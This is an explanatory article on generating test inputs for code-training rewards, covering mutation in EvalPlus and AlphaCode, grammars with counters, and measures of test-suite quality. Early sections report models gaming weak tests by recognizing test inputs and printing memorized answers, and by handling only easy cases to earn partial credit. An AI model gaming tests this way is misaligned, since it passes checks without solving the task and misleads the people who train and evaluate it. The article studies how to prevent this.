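# Generating test inputs for code rewards: type-aware mutation, grammars and language-model-written generators

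## Why does a code reward need generated inputs?

Developers train language models to write programs partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming problem several times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring procedure usually runs the *candidate program*, the one the model wrote, on a set of test inputs and compares each output with that of a *reference solution*, a program that people trust to be correct.

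A reference solution can compute the correct output for any new input, so adding a test takes only an input and one more program run. How well the reward separates right programs from wrong ones therefore depends largely on the choice of inputs. Because hand-written inputs are few, researchers produce them automatically by altering existing inputs, expanding grammars that describe the input format, or having a language model write a program that prints inputs. Any such procedure is called an *input generator*.

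### How tests become a reward

Most training runs use an all-or-nothing reward. *DeepCoder* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open 14-billion-parameter coding model, used a reward of 1 if a program passed every test sampled for the problem and 0 otherwise, with a time limit of 6 to 12 seconds per test. The team decided against partial credit, such as K/N for passing K out of N tests. A model can get partial credit by printing the answers to tests it has seen or by handling only the simple cases. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of contest problems with rebuilt tests, used the same rule with rewards of +1 and −1.

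The choice between those two scales matters less than it seems, because many training algorithms normalize the reward. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and its close relatives, the model writes a group of programs for one problem, and program *i* with reward *R*ᵢ receives the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*),

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes a program more likely in future, a negative one less likely. Replacing 1 and 0 with +1 and −1 leaves every advantage unchanged.

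The formula also shows how a mistaken verdict changes the advantages. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained on groups of eight. If two programs out of eight are correct, accurate tests give each correct program an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the tests let one wrong program through (a *false positive*), it gets +1.29, the same as the two correct ones. If they instead reject one of the correct programs (a *false negative*), it gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. If they reject all eight, every advantage is zero. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that such a task uses up computing time and yields no gradient, the signal that training follows.

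### A wrong program that passes

HumanEval is a widely used set of 164 short Python problems, each with a description, a reference solution and hand-written tests. Problem 58 asks for a function that takes two lists and returns their common elements, sorted and without duplicates. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a nearly correct solution that ChatGPT wrote. The program collects the common elements and sorts them, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set and back to a list, presumably to remove duplicates, although none remain. Python sets are unordered, so this conversion may undo the sorting.

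It passed anyway because the set happens to come back in ascending order on all four of the problem's tests. The copy of HumanEval on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists their expected outputs as `[1, 5, 653]`, `[2, 3]`, `[2, 3, 4]` and the empty list. The standard Python interpreter stores each small integer in a set in a slot given by its remainder on division by the size of an internal table, as the discussion thread *why is the set 1 3 5 7 always ordered in python* explains. A small set's table has eight slots, so 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4, and reading the slots in turn gives them back sorted. The number 653 has remainder 5, but 5 already occupies that slot, so the interpreter puts 653 in a later one, and it still comes after 5.

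An 8 breaks the pattern, since its remainder is 0. On their conference poster Liu and colleagues give the exposing input, `[6, 8, 1]` for both lists:

| Program | Output on `[6, 8, 1]` and `[6, 8, 1]` |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | `[1, 6, 8]` |
| ChatGPT's program | `[8, 1, 6]` |

This input is ordinary. Any two lists that share an 8 and one smaller positive number would work. None of the four original tests includes such a pair, but a procedure that drew short random lists of small integers would soon produce one.

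A gap in the test suite is worse than random noise in the reward. Zhang stresses that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it. Random errors tend to average out over many attempts, whereas a weak suite keeps rewarding the same mistake.

### Why inputs are scarce

HumanEval has 9.6 tests per problem on average, but four easy problems, such as adding two numbers, have about a hundred random checks each. Without those four problems, the average is 7.3. MBPP, another popular set of short Python problems, has 3.1 tests per problem by Zhang's count. Writing good tests by hand is slow, and Wang and colleagues judge it too expensive for training sets, which contain thousands of problems. Automatic generation takes less work. Liu and colleagues' system, EvalPlus, raised HumanEval's average to 764.1 tests per problem.

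Small test suites also cause problems in training, where the model sees the same problems repeatedly. Luo and colleagues dropped every problem with fewer than five tests because the model tended to learn to recognize the common test inputs and print memorized answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, classes this kind of reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, in which the model exploits information that has leaked to it, whereas ordinary false positives arise passively from gaps in the tests.

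Contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder have published thousands of problems and judge each submission on demanding tests, but they keep most of the test data private. The problem statements are public, and very often so are correct solutions. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that more than 100,000 problems have both. AtCoder has released some official tests, which He, Choi and colleagues (2025) used in *HARDTESTGEN* to check their own synthetic ones, but they found that the human-written tests for most problems are proprietary. They could still submit a program to the original site and read the verdict. This works for a one-time check of a test suite but is far too slow for a reward, since each training step of DeepCoder evaluated programs on 1,024 problems, with at least five tests each.

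So for a very large number of problems the statement and the reference solution are at hand, and the inputs are missing.

### The parts of a test suite and how each one fails

A contest-style test suite has four working parts, and a fault in each leaves its own kind of error in the reward.

If the input generator produces too few inputs, or inputs that are too easy, wrong programs pass (false positives), as ChatGPT's did on problem 58.

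A problem statement normally restricts what inputs a program may receive, but a generator can produce inputs that break this restriction. The restriction is called the *precondition*, and an input that satisfies it is *valid*. A *validator* is a program that checks whether an input is valid, so that the suite can discard those that aren't. HumanEval's problem 69 shows why this check is needed. The input should be a non-empty list of positive integers, and the program must return the greatest integer that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or −1 if there is none. The reference solution counts occurrences in an array indexed by the integers themselves. On the invalid list `[-1, 2]`, Python interprets the index −1 as the last position, which belongs to the 2, so the reference solution counts two 2s and returns 2. A candidate that counts correctly returns −1, and the tests reject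 it. Invalid inputs mainly cause false negatives like this one. A validator that is too strict discards legitimate edge cases, which lets wrong programs pass.

The reference solution may itself be wrong. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's own solutions, affecting 11% of the problems: ten with faulty logic, five that mishandled edge cases and three that were too slow. One solution, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because a missing pair of brackets applied a rule for 30-day months to every month. Judged against this solution, a correct candidate fails on that date and a candidate with the same bug passes. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed the bug, but once someone added inputs that did, correct programs would have lost their reward. Liu and colleagues therefore re-implemented all the reference solutions when they enlarged the suite.

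The last component is the *checker*, which decides whether an output is acceptable. Comparing two strings is often enough, but many problems have more than one right answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of ordering the nodes of a directed graph so that every arrow points forward. A graph with *n* nodes can have up to *n*! such orders, too many to store. Other problems accept decimal answers within a tolerance, or "YES" as well as "Yes". He and colleagues needed a special checker for 25.4% of the problems in their dataset. A checker that accepts only the reference solution's exact output rejects correct programs, while one that is too lenient accepts wrong ones.

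*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) builds all of these parts with language models. It likewise uses the validator to reduce false negatives and the generator to reduce false positives.

### Measuring the errors

Researchers measure how good a test suite is by running it on programs they already know to be correct or incorrect, usually from the verdict of the original contest site. Suppose a model has written 1,000 programs, of which 200 are correct. The counts below are invented.

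| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Wrong programs | 120 (false positives) | 680 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR), also called *recall*, is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, here 180/200 or 90%. The *false negative rate* is the remaining 10%. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that the tests reject, here 680/800 or 85%, and the *false positive rate* is the remaining 15%. Wang and colleagues use TPR and TNR for diagnosis. A low TPR suggests that something in the suite is broken, since valid tests should not fail a correct program, and a low TNR suggests that the inputs cover too little. The two rates need to be read together, because a suite that rejected every program would have a perfect TNR.

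*Precision* looks at the table by column. It is the share of accepted programs that are in fact correct, 180/300 or 60%. For a reward this is a telling number, because it says how much of what the model gets paid for deserves the payment. It also depends on how often the model is right. If π is the share of correct programs among all those written,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

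where FPR is the false positive rate. Keep the suite's error rates as they are and let the model solve half the problems it attempts: precision rises to 86%. Let it solve one in a hundred, as may happen on hard problems early in training, and precision falls below 6%. The same suite can be adequate for a strong model and nearly useless for a weak one. It follows that precision figures from different models or problem sets do not compare directly. TPR and TNR travel better, though TNR still depends on how subtle the mistakes in the sample are.

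Some studies also report one overall figure. Zhou and colleagues call it *consistency*, the share of all verdicts that agree with the official ones, which is 860 out of 1,000 in the table. It can also mislead when the groups differ in size, since rejecting everything would score 80% here.

### Valid and revealing at once

A generator must produce inputs that are valid and that expose wrong programs. These demands conflict under an all-or-nothing reward, because an extra input can only turn an acceptance into a rejection. If the rest of the suite is sound, adding a valid input should reject only wrong programs, but adding an invalid one may also reject correct programs. This risk grows with the number of inputs. If each input independently has a 1% chance of breaking the precondition, a suite of ten has a 90% chance of containing no invalid input, and a suite of a hundred has a 37% chance.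 Not every invalid input makes a correct program fail, but suites large enough to catch rare bugs need a generator that very rarely produces invalid inputs.

The inputs most likely to expose bugs also tend to be at the edge of what the problem statement allows, such as the largest permitted size, the smallest value or a degenerate case. The empty list is a natural test for any function that takes lists. It is one of the four original tests for problem 58, but it is invalid for problem 69, which promises a non-empty list and whose reference solution crashes on an empty one. A generator that stays well inside the limits avoids such invalid inputs but misses bugs at the boundary.

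The tradeoff between rejecting wrong programs and accepting correct ones varies considerably. He et al. compared a suite of inputs that a language model had written out directly with a fuller suite that added harder inputs from generator programs. On solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, the fuller suite raised average precision from 42.42% to 79.21%, while recall fell only from 92.28% to 91.69%. The pipeline filtered its inputs through a validator. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports a larger loss of correct programs. On one problem, generated tests cut the false positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct programs accepted dropped from 100% to 80.52%. On another, the new inputs took so long to process that most correct programs ran out of time. The study therefore limits how many known-correct programs the new tests may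 reject and first removes the tests that reject the most, so that one bad input does not exclude an otherwise useful problem from the training set.

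## How does type-aware mutation turn a few inputs into thousands?

Mutation takes a valid input, called a *seed input*, and changes a small part of it. The method comes from *fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see where it misbehaves. The earliest fuzzer fed random data into Unix programs, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2025) recount in *FrameShift*. Later fuzzers keep a collection of inputs and alter them, for instance by flipping bits or changing numbers.

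Blind changes of this kind work poorly for Python functions. For example, flipping the last bit of the opening bracket in `[3, 2]` turns it into a Z, so the text no longer describes a list. *Type-aware mutation* avoids this by checking the data type of each part of the input and applying a rule written for that type, so that each part keeps its type.

### From thirty seeds to a thousand inputs

EvalPlus, the system that Liu and colleagues built to enlarge HumanEval, divides the work between a language model and a mutation program. For each task, ChatGPT receives the reference solution, some existing test inputs as examples, and an instruction to think of interesting new ones. Three prompts with different instructions yield about 30 seeds per task. A language model can respect conditions that data types don't express, but it is too slow and expensive to write every input. Mutation costs almost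 nothing per input, so it supplies the bulk:

1. Put the seeds in a pool.
2. Draw one input from the pool at random and mutate it.
3. If the result meets the task's precondition, which Liu and colleagues wrote out as code for 83 of the 164 tasks, add it to the pool. Then return to step 2.

The target is 1,000 new inputs per task, within an hour. The rules for step 2 are short:

| Type | Possible changes |
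|---|---|
| Integer or float | Add or subtract 1 |
| Boolean | Pick true or false at random |
| None | Leave as it is |
| String | Remove a substring, repeat it, or replace it with a mutated version |
| List | Remove or repeat a random item; insert a mutated copy of an item, or put the mutated copy in its place |
| Tuple or set | Convert to a list, mutate the list, convert back |
| Dictionary | Remove a key with its value, mutate a value, or insert a mutated key with a mutated value |

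The rule for a compound type, such as a list, calls the mutation procedure again on the values inside it. Given `[[1, 2], "ab"]`, the procedure may pick the inner list, then pick the 2 inside that list and add 1. The result is `[[1, 3], "ab"]`, which has the same structure as the seed.

EvalPlus also collects fragments of data from earlier inputs and reuses them during mutation. Liu and colleagues added this mechanism to reduce the number of mutants that break subtle conditions. For example, if a function looks up a word in a list, a randomly altered word will almost never be in the list, but a reused one may be.

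Since accepted mutants go back into the pool, changes accumulate, but more slowly than one might expect. Suppose that every draw is uniform and that every mutant is valid. When the pool holds *k* inputs, the next mutant lies on average one step further from a seed than the inputs already there, which raises the pool's mean distance by 1/(*k* + 1). Growing from 30 inputs to 1,030 therefore gives a mean distance of

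1/31 + 1/32 + … + 1/1030 ≈ ln(1030/30) ≈ 3.5 mutations.

A typical input in the final suite is three or four small changes away from one ChatGPT wrote. Mutation changes numbers in steps of 1, so it can't get from 10 to a billion in so few changes, and it can turn 0.5 into 1.5 but not 0.49. Very large values and nearly equal values have to come from the seeds or from reused fragments. The instruction to ChatGPT to be inventive therefore matters a good deal, because mutation mostly produces inputs similar to the seeds.

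EvalPlus also works without feedback, keeping every valid mutant even if it exposes nothing new. Many fuzzers are instead *coverage-guided*, which means that they keep a mutant only if it makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached. Many of EvalPlus's inputs are redundant, and Liu and colleagues later cut the average suite to 16.1 tests with almost no change in the models' scores.

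### One seed through three mutations

HumanEval's problem 58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists, shows how the steps combine. Suppose the pool contains one of the problem's original inputs, the pair `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`. The random choices below are invented, but each follows the rules. The last two columns give the output of the reference solution and of ChatGPT's faulty program, which may return the elements out of order.

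| Step | First list | Second list | Reference | ChatGPT's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | `[5, 3, 2, 8]` | `[3, 2]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| Repeat an item | `[5, 3, 2, 8]` | `[3, 2, 2]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| Add 1 to an item | `[6, 3, 2, 8]` | `[3, 2, 2]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| Replace an item with a reused 8 | `[6, 3, 2, 8]` | `[3, 2, 8]` | `[2, 3, 8]` | `[8, 2, 3]` |

The first two mutants expose no bugs, but they stay in the pool because they are valid, and the first supplies the spare 2 that the last step overwrites. The last step also depends on reusing fragments, because changing the 3 in the second list to an 8 in steps of 1 would take five mutations of the same item, more than most inputs in the pool ever undergo.

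### HumanEval+ and its later history

Liu and colleagues ran this procedure on all 164 HumanEval tasks and named the resulting tests and corrected reference solutions HumanEval+. The suites average 764.1 tests, up from 9.6. The median is 982.5, so most tasks came close to the target. A minority fell far short, presumably because they have few distinct valid inputs, and the smallest suite has 12 tests.

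A suite of this size needs a different time limit. HumanEval originally allowed three seconds for all of a problem's tests together. HumanEval+ times each test separately and allows four times as long as the reference solution takes, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer.

The team then compared the two suites on programs from 26 models. Their main measure was pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with a single program. Under *greedy decoding*, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it writes one fixed program per task. With this method, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% (145 solved tasks) to 76.2% (125). The stricter tests rejected about one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that HumanEval had accepted. The largest relative drop was 23.1%, for InCoder-6.7B, a small and much weaker model that went from 26 solved tasks to 20. Its pass@1 fell by only 3.7 percentage points,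 compared with 12.2 for GPT-4.

The drops grew when models had more attempts. Under pass@100, a task counts as solved if any of 100 sampled programs passes the tests, so one wrong program that passes by luck is enough. The largest relative drop in pass@100 was 28.9%.

Some rankings changed as well. Under greedy decoding, ChatGPT solved 73.2% of the original HumanEval, level with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ahead of Phind-CodeLlama at 71.3%. Both of these open 34-billion-parameter models overtook ChatGPT on HumanEval+, where WizardCoder scored 64.6%, Phind 67.1% and ChatGPT 63.4%. These reversals only weakly support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that inadequate tests can misrank models, though such tests surely can in principle. WizardCoder's lead amounts to two tasks. When the team sampled programs at random, ChatGPT stayed about eight points ahead of WizardCoder on both suites, and Phind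 was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original one. The fall in absolute scores is much better supported, since it appears in nearly every model and at every number of attempts.

The enlarged suites needed a lot of maintenance afterwards. EvalPlus's release notes list corrections to the preconditions, inputs or reference solutions of individual HumanEval+ tasks in four separate versions, and task 32 appears in three of them. The project also produced MBPP+, which has 35 times as many tests as the original MBPP. The maintainers cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378 by removing those whose original hand-written tests were wrong. According to EvalPlus's project page, this change and some corrections to the expected outputs should raise scores by about four percentage points. Some apparent model failures were therefore errors in the benchmark. The latest release listed, from October 2024, added EvalPerf,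 a set of tasks and inputs for measuring the speed of generated code.

HumanEval+ no longer separates the strongest models well. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran eight recent models on it and found pass@1 between 90.73% and 95.24%. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 3.17 points below its GPT-5.4 on HumanEval+, but 46.05 points below it on the study's benchmark of business tasks. The study also reran four older OpenAI models with the standard prompt, and their scores differed from the published ones by 0.6 to 4.9 points. The 4.51-point spread among the eight recent models is about as wide as the largest of these differences. *Contamination*, the presence of the benchmark's problems in a model's training data, may also partly explain the high scores. The EvalPlus leaderboard relies on model providers to avoid it.

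Small models still have room to improve. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that four coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 34.1% to 78.0% on HumanEval+ and 46.0% to 71.2% on MBPP+.

### AlphaCode's contest inputs

A year before EvalPlus, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) used mutation to generate tests for programming contest problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes their DeepMind system for solving these problems and its dataset, CodeContests. They collected tests from Codeforces, but the site truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so the tests they could collect were few and short, with an average of 12.4 per problem in the validation set.

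To add more tests, the team mutated the existing inputs. Their program flipped bits in binary inputs, randomly raised or lowered integers, and swapped or changed characters in strings. It had no written preconditions for checking mutants, and kept one only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output on it. The program stopped working on a problem after 200 generated tests or 10 hours of processor time.

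For 6.3% of problems the program failed to generate 200 tests, which the team attributes to complex input formats. This figure seems to cover only the validation and test problems, which average 190.0 and 192.7 generated tests. The 13,328 training problems average 79.1, so far more than 6.3% of them must have fallen short of 200. Anyone who uses the training problems as a source of rewards therefore gets fewer generated tests per problem, on average, than in the suites whose quality the team measured.

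To measure that quality, the researchers took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and examined one accepted program for each by hand. They did this once with the original tests and once with the enlarged suite. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Tests used | Wrong | Correct but too slow | Correct and fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 13 | 6 |
| Enlarged | 2 | 21 | 27 |

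Li and colleagues report this as a fall in the false positive rate from 62% to 4%. Their rate is the share of wrong programs among those that pass the tests. This equals one minus precision, so precision rose from 38% to 96%.

The improvement is large, but mutation isn't the only cause. The team also dropped validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output, such as "YES", since a program that always printed that output could pass. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%.

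The enlarged suite still accepted slow programs. Among the accepted programs, the number that were correct but too slow rose from 13 to 21, mainly because the suite removed the wrong ones. An inefficient algorithm runs too slowly only on large inputs. The visible seeds were short, and neither changing a character nor adding 1 to a number makes an input much longer. A model trained against such a suite would get the full reward for an algorithm that the contest site would reject.

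### Where mutation breaks the input

HumanEval's functions take Python objects, and a Python list has a built-in length. Contest programs read plain text, in which one part often describes another. The AlphaCode paper uses a Codeforces problem called Backspace as its running example. The first line of the input gives the number of cases, and each case is two lines with one string on each. The sample input is 4 followed by four pairs of strings.

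If a mutation raises the 4 to 5, the input has one pair fewer than its count says. A Python program typically crashes when it tries to read the fifth pair, while a C++ program may continue with empty strings and print a fifth answer. The error is harder to notice if a mutation lowers the 4 to 3. Most correct programs read three pairs, print three answers and ignore the rest, so the mutated input can pass a check based on agreement between programs. A correct program that reads the whole text at once and splits it into pairs would then print four answers and fail the test.

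Adding a case is harder still, because it requires adding a pair of strings and raising the count at the same time. Either change alone makes the input invalid. A loop that makes one change at a time and discards every invalid input therefore can't add a fifth pair, though it can keep changing the letters in the existing four.

Green and colleagues measured this effect in security fuzzing, where file and message formats contain many such size fields. They gave five leading fuzzers one valid command for a security chip, with three nested size fields, each of which the program checks against the data. After 48 hours and ten repetitions, none of the fuzzers had found a resized command that passed the third check, and all the inputs that passed had the same sizes as the original command.

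FrameShift finds the size fields by experiment. It raises a number in the input by *N* and checks whether the program now executes less of its code. If so, it tries inserting *N* bytes at various places. When an insertion gets most of the lost code running again, the number was probably a size field, and the position of the insertion shows which data it measures. From then on, the fuzzer updates the number whenever it resizes that data. In the same test, two fuzzers with this addition found 14 and 8 resized commands that passed all three checks. That is few for so much computing time, but the other fuzzers had found none.

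A size field ties one number to one stretch of data, but other conditions involve the whole input. Take a function that accepts only palindromes, and the seed `racecar`. If a mutation changes one letter, the result is a palindrome only if that letter was the middle one, which happens 1 time in 7. For a palindrome of 101 letters, the chance is 1 in 101. Changing an outer letter requires a matching change at the other end, and again the filter removes the input after the first change. Some deletions near the middle work, such as removing `ce` to leave `racar`, but mutation still explores only a narrow set of variations. Liu and colleagues mention palindromes as a condition that is extremely difficult for traditional generators to satisfy, and as a reason to let ChatGPT write the seeds. That solves the problem for the 30 seeds, but the thousand mutants must still be palindromes.

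Mutation can break directed graphs without cycles in a similar way. Consider four nodes, numbered 1 to 4, and the arrows 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4. The integer rule can add or subtract 1 at either end of any arrow, which makes twelve possible mutations. Six of them produce an arrow from a node to itself, which is a cycle, and two refer to node 0 or node 5, which don't exist. Only four leave a valid graph. Adding an arrow can also break the graph, since six of the nine missing arrows would close a cycle.

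Removing an arrow never creates a cycle, so a filter that discards cyclic graphs keeps every deletion but blocks most additions. Over time, the pool fills with graphs that have few arrows. The surviving inputs are valid, but they tend to miss programs that fail only on dense graphs. A dense acyclic graph is much easier to build from scratch than to reach by mutation. A generator can put the nodes in a random order and draw only arrows that point forward.

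## How do grammars and constraints produce inputs that are valid by construction?

A generator that draws inputs at random and discards the invalid ones can be too slow to be practical. Suppose a function accepts only sorted lists, and the generator draws ten different numbers in random order. Only one of the 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders is ascending, so the generator needs about 3.6 million tries on average to produce one valid list. For twenty numbers, it needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

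Drawing ten numbers and sorting them takes much less computation than drawing random lists and filtering out the unsorted ones. Every attempt succeeds, and each set of ten numbers turns up exactly as often as it would have after filtering. Many other conditions have a similar recipe. To make a palindrome, for instance, a generator can draw the first half and append its mirror image. Inputs from such a recipe are *valid by construction*, because no step can break the condition.

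How a generator produces valid inputs also determines how often each one appears. Suppose it draws two numbers uniformly at random, each 1 or 2, and a valid list must be sorted. Discarding unsorted lists leaves `[1, 1]`, `[1, 2]` and `[2, 2]` equally likely, but sorting every list produces `[1, 2]` half the time, because it also turns `[2, 1]` into `[1, 2]`.

### Generator combinators

Programmers have long written such recipes with property-based testing libraries, which check that a stated property of a program holds on many random inputs. QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes published for the language Haskell in 2000, started this style of testing. Hypothesis is its best-known counterpart in Python. Both libraries supply simple generators and *combinators*, which are functions that build larger generators from smaller ones.

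In Hypothesis, `integers(0, 9)` draws a digit and `lists(integers(0, 9))` draws a list of digits. The `map` combinator applies a function to whatever a generator produces, so `lists(integers(0, 9)).map(sorted)` yields only sorted lists. The `flatmap` combinator uses one drawn value to choose the next generator:

```python
integers(1, 5).flatmap(
    lambda n: lists(integers(0, 9), min_size=n, max_size=n)
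              .map(lambda a: (n, a)))
```

This code draws *n*, then a list of *n* digits, and returns both, for example `(3, [4, 0, 7])`. The count always matches the list's length, which mutation that makes one change at a time could not guarantee.

Both libraries can also filter out inputs that break a condition, which works well when random inputs seldom break it. By default, QuickCheck runs 100 tests and gives up after discarding 1,000 inputs. The chance that 1,000 random orderings of ten numbers include an ascending one is about 1 in 3,600.

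### Context-free grammars

A *context-free grammar* describes the input format in a notation that a tool can use both to produce inputs and to check them, whereas a combinator program only produces them. *Inputs from Hell* (Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues, 2018) defines such a grammar as a tuple (*V*, *T*, *P*, *S*₀). *V* is a set of placeholders, called *nonterminals*, and *T* is a set of pieces of finished text, called *terminals*. *P* is the set of rules, each of which replaces one placeholder with a sequence of placeholders and text, and *S*₀ is the starting placeholder. The generator applies rules until no placeholders remain.

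Crump, Turcotte and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs*, use a small grammar for sums of whole numbers:

```
expr    → number "+" expr  |  number
number  → "0"  |  nonzero digit*
nonzero → "1" | "2" | … | "9"
digit   → "0"  |  nonzero
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives, and the star allows any number of repetitions, including none. The input `7+40` arises like this:

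expr ⇒ number + expr ⇒ 7 + expr ⇒ 7 + number ⇒ 7 + nonzero digit ⇒ 7 + 40

No sequence of choices produces `7+` or `07+40`, so the generator has nothing to discard. Generation is also fast. Crump and colleagues mention fuzzers that compile a grammar into code and produce millions of well-formed inputs per second.

"Context-free" means that a rule can replace its placeholder in the same way wherever the placeholder appears. The rule for `digit`, for example, does not depend on any number elsewhere in the text, but contest inputs require that kind of dependence.

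### Making *n* match the *n* numbers that follow

Sung, Aditi and colleagues (2025), in *LogiCase*, illustrate the problem with Codeforces problem 1369C. The first line of the input gives the number of cases, *t*. Each case has three lines: two integers *n* and *k*, then *n* integers *a*, then *k* integers *b*. A context-free grammar for this format looks as follows, with ⏎ for a line break and lower-case letters for numbers that the generator draws:

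```
S → t ⏎ T
T → T ⏎ n k ⏎ L ⏎ Z  |  n k ⏎ L ⏎ Z
L → L a  |  a
Z → Z b  |  b
```

Each time the generator expands `L`, it either adds another number or stops, regardless of *n*. If both choices are equally likely, `L` ends up with exactly *m* numbers with probability 1/2ᵐ. If the generator has drawn *t* = 1, *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the probability that it produces one case with three *a*'s and two *b*'s is 1/2 · 1/8 · 1/4 = 1/64. At *n* = 100, the first list alone has the right length with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰.

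One could write a separate rule for every value of *n*, but the problem allows *n* up to 200,000. If *n* had no upper limit, no context-free grammar would work.

Sung and colleagues therefore propose the *context-free grammar with counters* (CCFG), in which a placeholder can carry a number:

```
S  → t ⏎ Tₜ
Tᵢ → Tᵢ₋₁ ⏎ n k ⏎ Lₙ ⏎ Zₖ        T₁ → n k ⏎ Lₙ ⏎ Zₖ
Lᵢ → Lᵢ₋₁ aᵢ                     L₁ → a₁
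Zᵢ → Zᵢ₋₁ bᵢ                     Z₁ → b₁
```

Having drawn *n*, the generator attaches it to `L` as a counter. Each use of the rule for `Lᵢ` adds one number and lowers the counter by one. When the counter reaches 1, only the rule for `L₁` applies, and the list ends. With invented values, a complete run takes seven steps:

| Step | Rule and value drawn | Text so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, with *t* = 1 | `1 ⏎ T₁` |
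| 2 | T₁, with *n* = 3 and *k* = 2 | `1 ⏎ 3 2 ⏎ L₃ ⏎ Z₂` |
| 3 | L₃, with *a*₃ = 4 | `1 ⏎ 3 2 ⏎ L₂ 4 ⏎ Z₂` |
| 4 | L₂, with *a*₂ = 1 | `1 ⏎ 3 2 ⏎ L₁ 1 4 ⏎ Z₂` |
| 5 | L₁, with *a*₁ = 5 | `1 ⏎ 3 2 ⏎ 5 1 4 ⏎ Z₂` |
| 6 | Z₂, with *b*₂ = 1 | `1 ⏎ 3 2 ⏎ 5 1 4 ⏎ Z₁ 1` |
| 7 | Z₁, with *b*₁ = 2 | `1 ⏎ 3 2 ⏎ 5 1 4 ⏎ 2 1` |

People who set contest problems already write the link between a list and its length by hand. In TCFrame, a framework for generating contest tests, they declare a number `N` and a list `A` whose size is `N`.

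A counter controls how many numbers appear. Their values come from a separate list of constraints, such as *n* ≤ 10⁵, and the generator draws each value within its range. This can still produce invalid inputs. For example, the full statement of Codeforces problem 1369C also requires the *k* numbers *b* to add up to *n*, a condition that the shortened format above leaves out. The run in the table meets it by luck, since 2 + 1 = 3. If each *b* is drawn independently between 1 and *n*, then for *n* = 100 and *k* = 10 the sum is right about once in 58 million tries. The generator can again construct valid values directly by putting 100 items in a row, choosing 9 of the 99 gaps between them as dividers, and counting the items in each of the ten groups, but counting repetitions does not provide that step.

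### Teaching a model to write the grammars

Every problem needs its own grammar, so Sung and colleagues wrote CCFGs by hand for 1,500 problems from CodeContests and trained a model on 1,200 of them. They used 271 of the other 300 for evaluation, after dropping 6 that had no known wrong programs and 23 that their software could not handle. They sorted the 271 by the difficulty of the input format. The 159 easy problems had only plain variables, the 101 normal ones had one counted repetition, and the 11 hard ones had several.

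The CcfgT5 system consists of two copies of CodeT5, a small code model from 2021. One copy translates the input specification into grammar rules, and the other translates it into constraints. Each generates several candidates, and the system selects a pair. Splitting the task this way causes some errors. In Codeforces problem 103C, *p* lines follow the first, each containing one integer *x*ᵢ. The grammar copy wrote a single variable `xi` without a counter, while the constraint copy wrote 1 ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *n*, so the grammar and the constraint did not match. In another problem, the constraint copy reproduced an English sentence about the number of digits instead of writing a formula.

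A correct grammar does not determine how large the inputs should be. If the generator draws *n* uniformly between 1 and 200,000, a list of 20 or fewer numbers appears once in 10,000 inputs. Sung and colleagues therefore sample a variable with lower limit *m* and range *r* in four ways: from *m* to *m* + *r* (the whole range), from *m* to *m* + log *r*, from *m* to *m* + log log *r*, or at the minimum *m*. With natural logarithms, the upper limits of the first three in the example are 200,000, about 13 and about 3. The generator makes ten long, ten medium and ten short tests, and a minimum-value test replaces one short test if it succeeds. The main comparison uses four short, three medium and three long tests from these thirty.

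### What LogiCase measured

A test counts as valid if the hand-written grammar can parse it. *Element-based validity* is the share of individual tests that are valid, and *set-based validity* is the share of problems whose tests are all valid. A problem with nine valid tests and one invalid test has 90% element-based validity but does not count as valid in the set-based measure.

To measure effectiveness, the team took up to ten wrong programs per problem and compared their outputs with the most common output among up to ten correct programs. *Element-based effectiveness* is the average share of wrong programs that a single test exposes. *Set-based effectiveness* is the share that at least one test in the suite exposes. A suite with any invalid test scores zero on both.

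| Source of the tests | Problems with a usable suite | Validity, element (%) | Validity, set (%) | Effectiveness, element (%) | Effectiveness, set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests from CodeContests | 270 | 99.63 | 99.63 | 31.71 | 39.63* |
| Private tests from CodeContests | 208 | 76.75 | 76.75 | 39.93 | 70.89* |
| Mutated tests from CodeContests | 269 | 77.95 | 30.26 | 18.25 | 28.08* |
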